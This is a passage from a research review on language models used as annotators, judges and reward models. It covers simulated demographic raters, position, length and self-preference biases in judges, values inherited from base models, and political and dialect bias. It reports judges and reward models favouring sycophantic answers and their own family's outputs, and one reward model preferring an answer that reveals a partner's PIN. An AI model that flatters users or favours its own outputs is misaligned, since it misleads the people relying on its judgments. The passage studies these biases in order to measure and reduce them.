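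The studies also make different comparisons. Amin and colleagues compare models with people, while Occhipinti and colleagues compare a model with itself before and after the prompt names a group. A model could beat a single person's guess with or without the group named, and still do worse when it is named. The losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found were largest for Black annotators, whereas most of the evidence for accurate estimates concerns women and men. Amin and colleagues also found, where they looked at race, that their models were less accurate for Black raters than for White ones.

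The two studies partly agree about post-training. Both found that it made a model a better annotator overall but added a systematic error. In the matched models that Amin and colleagues tested, post-training made estimates far more consistent but usually more biased. The base version of Gemma 3 12B, for example, was off by less than 1 point on average, and the tuned version by almost 10.

A direct test would ask the same models both questions about the same texts and include a version that names no group. Until someone runs this test, a developer who needs a group's average has good reason to ask for a percentage and check it against a sample of that group. The developer can use the percentage directly in reward-model training as the share of annotators who prefer an answer, but it doesn't show how opinions vary within the group.

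### Learning from a person's own judgments

Demographic labels may carry too little information. Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's ratings in DEMO from the text alone, from the text and the annotator's demographics, or from the text and an ID number unique to the annotator. For new texts rated by people already in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number did not improve them further.

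Demographics barely improved predictions over the text alone for people the model had never seen, because the model had been using demographics as a substitute for the ID number. If only one annotator in the data is an Asian woman in her early thirties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. Accuracy rose most for people with unique descriptions. It did not rise consistently for annotators who shared a description with many others, so the model had learned almost nothing about groups.

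In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues tried to imitate individual annotators without training a model. They collected 4,200 preference judgments from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either answer or stay neutral. They gave a model up to eight of a person's past judgments in the prompt and asked it to predict that person's other judgments. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken explanations or a log of their clicks.

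The best setup that worked on both tasks gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of the annotator's judgments with their explanations. It correctly predicted 58% of harmlessness judgments and 56% of helpfulness judgments, compared with 48% and 50% for the same model with no information about the annotator. Click logs usually made predictions worse. Across all setups, accuracy was about three to four points higher with examples from the right person than with examples from someone else, so part of the gain came from learning about the individual.

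These gains are smaller than they look, because overall the method did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent choice. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, it recovered the annotator's label 36% to 37% of the time. Picking one of the three options at random would succeed 33% of the time on these items, and predicting the majority label would always fail. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study also did not have annotators repeat their judgments, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

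A model predicts a person's labels better when it is trained on that person's past labels than when it is given a description of their habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used two data sets in which four annotators gave labels and explanations. In one, where annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen3 4B matched an annotator's label 47% of the time with no information about the person and 49% with a written profile of their habits. A profile plus 50 examples raised this to 55%, and training a separate version of the model on that person's labels raised it to 64%.

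Chen and colleagues then trained each version to prefer its own annotator's answers over other annotators' equally valid answers. This generally made the explanations more recognisable as that person's but did not consistently make the labels more accurate. Prompting much larger models closed some of the gap. Four annotators per data set are too few to show how well the approach scales, and each had supplied hundreds of labels. The method can extend a person's judgments to new texts only if a developer has already collected judgments from that person.

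### Flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect language models to imitate members of identity groups poorly. First, text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, and text that mentions a group may well come from an outsider, so a model told to speak as a member may repeat what outsiders think members would say. Second, training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which discourages unusual answers even when many members of a group would give them.

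One study compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. On questions about daily life and politics, the models' imitations of non-binary people and people with impaired vision were more like outsiders' imitations than members' own answers. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. Making GPT-4's output more random did not fix this, since it turned into nonsense before it became as varied in meaning as people's answers.

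Annotation tasks were an exception. Wang and colleagues found no sign that models answered like outsiders when judging whether messages were toxic, because naming an identity barely changed the models' answers. They consider simulated annotators acceptable in some such cases, for example when a data set would be too expensive for people to label. But their toxicity test used only three messages. Occhipinti and colleagues used 1,500 comments and found clear shifts in the models' answers, so the earlier test may have been too small to detect them.

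Flattening also appears in labels. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, had Llama 2 13B label tweets about Brexit for hate speech as six people. Three of the original human annotators were Muslims or immigrants, and three were researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the humans was 0.35, where 1 is perfect, while agreement among the simulated people was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how random the output was. In a second data set, about abusive messages to chatbots, six of the eight simulated people did not correspond to any real annotator. The model is old, and the simulated people may agree more partly because they make fewer careless mistakes, but a developer who pools labels from eight personas of one model may have far fewer than eight independent opinions.

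Wang and colleagues also object on moral grounds that outsiders have often spoken for disabled people and other marginalised groups, and that replacing those groups with simulations repeats the practice. More accurate simulations would not answer this objection, which is about who takes part in a decision. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes settings the participation of affected people can matter more than statistical accuracy. They recommend using models for broad estimates and keeping human annotators for regular audits and for groups that are small or hard to represent.

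## Experiments on what sways a judge

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels shows how often they disagree, but not which feature of the text caused the disagreement. To find the cause, researchers show the judge the same pair of answers twice and change one thing the second time. They might swap the order of the answers, pad one with extra words, or tell the judge who wrote one of them.

### Changing one feature at a time

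Real answers differ in several features at once. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs. Longer answers often contain more information, so the judge could be rewarding length, information or both, and its agreement rate with people would not show which. A researcher can test the effect of length by rewriting an answer to make the same points in twice as many words. If the verdict changes, the extra words caused the change.

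A judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so a changed verdict after an alteration may not be due to the alteration. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending each original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the alteration. For example, if swapping the answers changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 9, the excess is 6 in 100.

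The experiments consisted of 12 tests, most from an earlier benchmark called CALM, on two judges from 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and five from 2026. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. Swapping the order still changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance for one of the 2024 judges and 21 more for the other. For the 2026 judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6.

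GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers that were padded to make them longer, but all five newer judges penalized padding and often rejected the better answer when it was padded. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this, because rejecting that answer is correct anyway. Lukassen and colleagues saw the same problem with invented citations when they tested eight typed decision models, which are judges that are cheap to run and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical model picked the better answer 66% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer contained an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer did.

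The newer judges react to tone and citations as strongly as the older ones. On questions with a definite answer, padding and emotional rewriting cut the newer judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. Some of these reactions may be reasonable. Both answers to these questions were correct and the better one was only clearer, so an angry or fearful rewrite could have removed that clarity. Some of the invented citations were also implausible, and the judges may have been right to distrust them.

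Despite the improvement on order, some new judges have a position bias, including all eight decision models. Two of these models are built on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, while the two models built on it changed 26 and 27. A developer who switches to a cheaper version of a tested judge therefore has to test that version too.

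### Flattery, padding and vagueness

People may react to the same change that sways a judge, so a changed verdict is not always a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had people compare the altered answers too. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature and then rewrote the result to remove it, so the model had rewritten both versions in each pair. One sycophantic version of an answer about the benefits of exercise opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

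For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote served as the human standard. The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the judge and the human majority disagree. A judge can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. For example, if both pick the jargon-filled answer half the time but always on different questions, their skews are identical and miscalibration is 100%.

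Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. The real gap may be somewhat smaller, because people could declare a tie, which the formula counts as not picking the sycophantic answer. The human figure means that people were divided about flattery, not that they disliked it, and using one of these models in their place would make an even split look like a large majority.

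The study's four reward models were, if anything, slightly less drawn to sycophancy than people. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. The labels they were trained on may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, when only one answer used a list, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. This is consistent with reward models exaggerating weak patterns in their training data, although the data showed no comparable pattern for vagueness or length that would explain their share of the effect.

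### Favouritism or better answers?

Self-preference is harder to test, because nobody can change who wrote a text without changing the text. If a Qwen judge usually prefers answers by Qwen models, those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a preference can be. Judges from four families of open models compared answers that models from all four families gave to 194 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a judge's own family.

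The obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers. The corrected measure takes one family's answers and compares the support they get from that family's judge with the support the same answers get from the other three families' judges.

| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Obvious measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
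|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Across the four families, the obvious measure of a judge's favouritism has a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased, though the other judges also liked Qwen's answers. The other judges liked Yi's answers least, and the Yi judge looks fair only because its favouritism made up for their weakness. Corrected for this, the lifts run from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard with a language model as judge. If such a lift moved the labels on an evenly matched pair from 50% to 56.7%, a model trained on them using the training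 formula with β = 5 would write the favoured answer about 79% of the time.

Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not reduce judges' preference for answers from their own model family, although only two people supplied the verdicts and they agreed on just two-thirds of items. Familiarity may explain much of this preference. A judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers, and accounting for this difference cut the measured preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity is the cause, since a judge may find some text both more predictable and better for the same reason.

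The order of the answers mattered even more. Judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate that high. If a judge picks the answer it favours with probability p each time, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, about the rate expected if it picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. These models date from 2024, and the newest general-purpose judges are much more consistent.

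### Does capability help?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models for bias toward their own answers to 100 tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point out of ten. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, how often the model chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

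LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

A model's capability made little difference to how much it favoured itself. The models' accuracy on 100 pairs with an obvious winner had a correlation of only about 0.17 with their self-preference, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 20 models. The 13 models that were right at least 80% of the time include both LongCat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues write that stronger models often favour themselves more, but their figures support only the weaker conclusion that skill at judging does not prevent the bias.

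The baseline also fails to cancel a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, though it is meant to. Either answer in a baseline pair can serve as the given answer, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It therefore corrects only for inconsistency. If a model prefers long answers and also writes them, the measure counts that as self-preference.

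Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of writing style by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models, most of them from 2026, repeatedly picked 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, then scored one another's picks on seven-point scales. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own picks higher average scores, Kimi K2.6 by more than a point. But almost every judge gave Kimi's picks high scores. After adjustments for the quality of the picks and the strictness of the judges, models favored their own picks by an average of 0.18 points. This fell to zero when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Individual judges still varied widely, so biases in opposite directions, like those that Yang and colleagues found, may have canceled out in the average.

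Author labels had a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues described the same picks to a judge either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges scored higher with it. In a second test, on research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

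### Errors and tastes

Choosing an answer because it came first or because a label named its author is an error by almost any standard, including the judge's own instructions. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found another error. Judges were almost always more lenient in applying a rule when it came with others, and the inconsistency grew with the number of rules. In one case, an assistant had encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 ruled that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the same rule within OpenAI's full Model Spec. Someone could reasonably prefer a strict or a lenient reading, but the reading shouldn't depend on how many unrelated rules the judge is shown.

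Other differences between judges are matters of taste. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. In one example, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found plan A more insightful. Yet the 19 split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

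To measure these priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall verdict from its verdicts on the attributes:

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)}}$$

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose plan A is more insightful (d = +1), plan B is more specific (d = −1), and b is 0. A judge with weights of 1 for insight and 0.5 for specificity would have a 62% chance of picking plan A. For a judge with the weights reversed, the chance would be 38%, even though the d values are the same.

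The fitted weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. For example, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, while Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness. The weights describe a judge's choices and may not match how it reaches them.

Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than priorities. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66% of the time, compared with 92% for harmfulness. When judges disagree about a fact, usually one of them is wrong. Average agreement is high partly because judges agree on attributes that matter less to the verdict.

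A preference for long or flattering answers is partly error and partly taste. Some people want a short answer and others want every detail, but hardly anyone wants padding. Cao and colleagues found that longer answers tended to win in one collection of preference labels and lose in another. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people were evenly divided over the flattering answers, so a developer has to decide whether to match that division or discourage flattery anyway.

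### How well the remedies work

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts stops a judge from favouring an answer because of its position, but doubles the number of judgements. For the typed decision models, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Averaging also turns a reversed verdict into a tie, which hides any real preference the judge had. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the average same-family lift was 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, compared with 6.7 overall. The higher figure is not a better estimate, because the steadier judges supplied more of those pairs, but it shows that order effects can mask favouritism. An alternative for training data is to show each pair once in random order, as in AlpacaFarm, which takes half as many judgements and turns position bias into random error.

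Hiding the author's name removes the effect of an explicit label and takes no extra effort, but it can't hide a familiar style. It would not remove the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues measured, because their judges already compared answers without being told who wrote them. Balancing the model families on a panel of judges, including a panel used as a training reward, at least stops one family's preferences from dominating.

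Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own answers. LongCat's bias fell by 70%, so the other three improved much less on average. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

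Training can correct a known bias, but it can also make a model disagree with people more. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the reward models' training data, exaggerated one feature in the rejected answer and trained the models to keep rejecting that answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in the models' scores on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but only 3.4 on length. On sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because these reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the training widened that gap. The same training might help the language-model judges that favoured flattery, but the study did not try it on them. Liao and colleagues report that further training of the judge and clearer rules both reduced inconsistent reading of the rules,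 but prompting the judge to reason in a set structure did not reliably help.

When judges differ in taste, someone has to decide whose taste to follow. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes but changed how much each attribute counted, fitting the new weights to labels from the source they wanted to match. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per source, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four models compared, but fine-tuning did better for three of them when it could use all the labels. Some sources were human annotators, while others were language models or benchmarks, so a reweighted judge is only as representative as the labels used to fit its weights.

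## Experiments tracing a reward model's values to its base model

A reward model has leanings before training on preference labels begins, so even labels that perfectly match the intended annotators may not determine every score. Developers generally build a reward model from a language model, usually one that already follows instructions, by replacing its last layer. As *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes, the old layer turned the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the new one turns it into a single number, the reward. The other layers start out unchanged. Training on preference labels then adjusts them, but labels about recipes and computer code provide little signal for changing how the model treats freedom or family.

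Papers often call this starting model a "base model" even when it has already had instruction training. The choice of starting model clearly affects accuracy, though any effect on values is harder to measure. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports large differences in performance from changing the starting model alone. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, training on the same labels gave an average score of 68.2 when starting from an early version of Tülu 3 8B and 73.3 when starting from Qwen 2.5 7B.

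### Scoring one-word answers

Researchers can look for a reward model's values by having it score every possible one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models and the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring about 128,000 tokens for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for each built on Google's Gemma 2. Two of the ten came from the same developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "freedom" highest.

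In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a pattern by putting 54 questions to ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the questions were rewordings of "the greatest thing ever" and half of "the worst thing ever". Scoring the whole vocabulary for all 54 questions would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary covers agency (words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friendship").

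When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the data followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

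The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less consistent results. As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse for "the worst thing", but only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher both times, perhaps because it scores them well as answers to almost any prompt.

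Public models cannot show what causes the difference because their developers used different labels and methods. Size is also confounded with family, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion.

### The reward implied by two models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues first compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The same split appeared in the versions with and without instruction training.

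They then turned the comparison into a reward. Training with a penalised reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β × reward), and the relation also works backwards. For any two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{P_2(y \mid x)}{P_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The constant c(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The difficulty is that the ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. Invented figures show why this helps:

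| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 1% | 40% | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.1 | −0.44 |
| A stray piece of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 6.9 | almost 0 |

The raw ratio ranks the code first, while the weighted score ranks "Freedom" first. The weighted score measures where Gemma's and Llama's answers differ most, but it is no longer the exact reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they used the weighted score to compare the copy with the original, they identified all ten words.

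In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens they share, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, perhaps partly because larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, which increases the weights.

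### The same labels on different starting models

The best evidence of inheritance comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical labels and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. When they used 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. Training on the labels narrowed it over the first four saved copies, after which it stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

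The researchers then varied the number of labels, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The gap shrank as the number of labels grew, and the choice of collection made little difference. Closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

Two other comparisons suggest that this number is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both other models after 106,000 pairs. With the Skywork labels, the difference did not shrink at all during training. A public pair of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, the method used to train that pair is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved its values.

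The experiment is convincing evidence that the starting model caused the difference between the reward models, because nothing else changed, but the figure of 100,000 is rough. It comes from one question, two small models and one training run for each amount of data. The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training every weight might have moved the reward models further from where they began. Because both starting models had already had instruction training, the experiment cannot separate the effects of learning from internet text from those of Meta's and Google's later training. The only evidence on that question is the split in the 82 nouns, which existed before instruction training.

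Inheritance means that the starting model's leanings can reach an assistant by two routes. The penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model, and the reward may favour the same leanings if the reward model comes from the same family. The preference matching that Xiao and colleagues proposed closes only the first route. If a model of that family also supplies the labels, its leanings can also enter through them, which is a third route. A developer could not detect the second route by auditing the labels, but could by training two reward models from different families on the same labels. If their scores disagree on a contested question, the labels alone did not determine those scores.

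### Full answers and finished assistants

The main doubt about these results is whether they hold for longer text, since assistants aren't trained to give one-word answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but such a search produces strings that no assistant would write.

*RewardBench 2* had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu rank eight language models' ordinary answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own family slightly higher than the other groups did. The difference remained when the comparison included only reward models trained on the same labels. This shows that the reward models inherited a preference for certain writing, which need not involve any opinion.

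It is also unclear how much inheritance survives at the scale of the largest data sets. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million pairs, about 250 times as many as in the largest controlled run. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models, which share a training procedure but not a starting model. The researchers gave each model questions it could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B favoured agreeing with the user 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the version built on Qwen3 8B. This seven-point gap is modest evidence of inheritance, since the two models faced different sets of questions. The study did not test agency or communion.

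Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, looked at trained assistants instead of reward models. They combined two starting models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two sets of preference labels and two training methods, for eight versions in all. In one test, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one to five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers then worked out which weights best explained the choices:

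$$U = w_{\text{inform}}\,U_{\text{inform}} + w_{\text{kind}}\,U_{\text{kind}} + w_{\text{appear}}\,U_{\text{appear}}$$

The first term rewards telling the truth about the cake, the second rewards making the baker feel good, and the third rewards being seen to strike a particular balance between the two.

Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did, whichever labels and method the researchers used. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, raised the weight on informing, while training on Anthropic's human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models never converged. The starting model's influence therefore outlasted one pass through the data, but it might fade with longer training.

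Some values fade quickly in post-training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) began with a model that developers had trained to show compassion for animals before post-training. It scored 60.2% on a 30-question test. Training it to imitate helpful answers cut the score to 35.7%, while training it on code left the score about the same (65.2%). A value added late may be easier to lose than one spread through the original training text, and the content of the post-training data matters as well as the amount.

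### Political statements

Yang's survey compared reward models with demographic groups. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested their political leanings more directly, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three public reward models tested gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Human preferences in the training data could explain this, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, and four data sets of facts. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

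One possible cause of the political lean is political content in the facts. The researchers found such content in about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Style is another possible cause, because if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalise those words. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one data set, which language models had written, but not on the other three.

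The results by topic fit poorly with the idea that the models lean left because left-leaning statements are more often true, at least where science bears on them. The truth-trained models leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, and they scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and taxes.

That leaves the base model as a plausible source, and Christian and colleagues present pretraining as the answer to the question that Fulay and colleagues left open. But Christian and colleagues did not test political statements, and every truth-trained model came from Pythia, so there is no other model family for comparison. The statements Fulay and colleagues used are also a weakness, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sides and may have written more persuasive statements for the left.

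*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. It also found that a model's benchmark rank did not predict its gender and occupational biases.

### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers, first in mainstream American English and then in a machine translation into African American English. Every model chose the better answer less often after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly favoured the refusal when the question began "What is my partner's", but favoured an answer giving the PIN when it began "What my partner".

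The models also gave the translated answers lower scores, even when the question was in African American English. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to answer questions in African American English with mainstream English. Awkward translation may explain part of this, because the translation rules change spelling and grammar mechanically, and speakers had rated the results as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. However, those texts had no question attached, whereas reward models normally score answers to questions.

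Mire and colleagues suggest that preference data contain too little African American English, but a reward model could also inherit a preference for mainstream English from its base model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favoured mainstream continuations of text in African American English.

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less stable pattern. Reward models scored single words found only in African American English higher than words found only in mainstream English, but they often penalised the dialect in full passages of reasoning, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. A fixed preference inherited from the base model would not reverse like this. The reversal also weakens the case for judging a reward model by its scores for single words, since training uses scores for full texts and, at least for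 dialect, the two often showed opposite preferences.

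## Experiments tracing labels into the trained model

A reward model gets some of its leanings from its starting model, and labels can add others. Researchers measure what the labels add by controlling the opinions in the training data and then questioning the trained model.

### Training on a known mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their training data from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew poll questions. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept the questions on which the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained on half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and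 tested on the other half.

Each training set had eleven versions, with the first group's answer in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the examples and the second group's answer in the rest. The experiment therefore shows how a known degree of slant in the labels affects the trained model. Because the labels came from human polls, it doesn't show what a model would learn from any particular simulated annotator.

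The researchers trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five ways. In all five, the model first learned to imitate example answers. One stopped there, and the others continued with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with GRPO, or with both in either order. In the DPO stage, each example marked one group's answer as better than the other's. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to a prompt (eight in this study), and training favours those that score above the set's average. The last stage of each sequence used the uneven mix of opinions, and any earlier stages used an even mix.

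The agreement score compares how many of the trained model's answers match each group's most common answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. If p is the share of training examples with the first group's answer, the amplification score is

$$\text{amplification} = \begin{cases} \text{agreement} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{agreement} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

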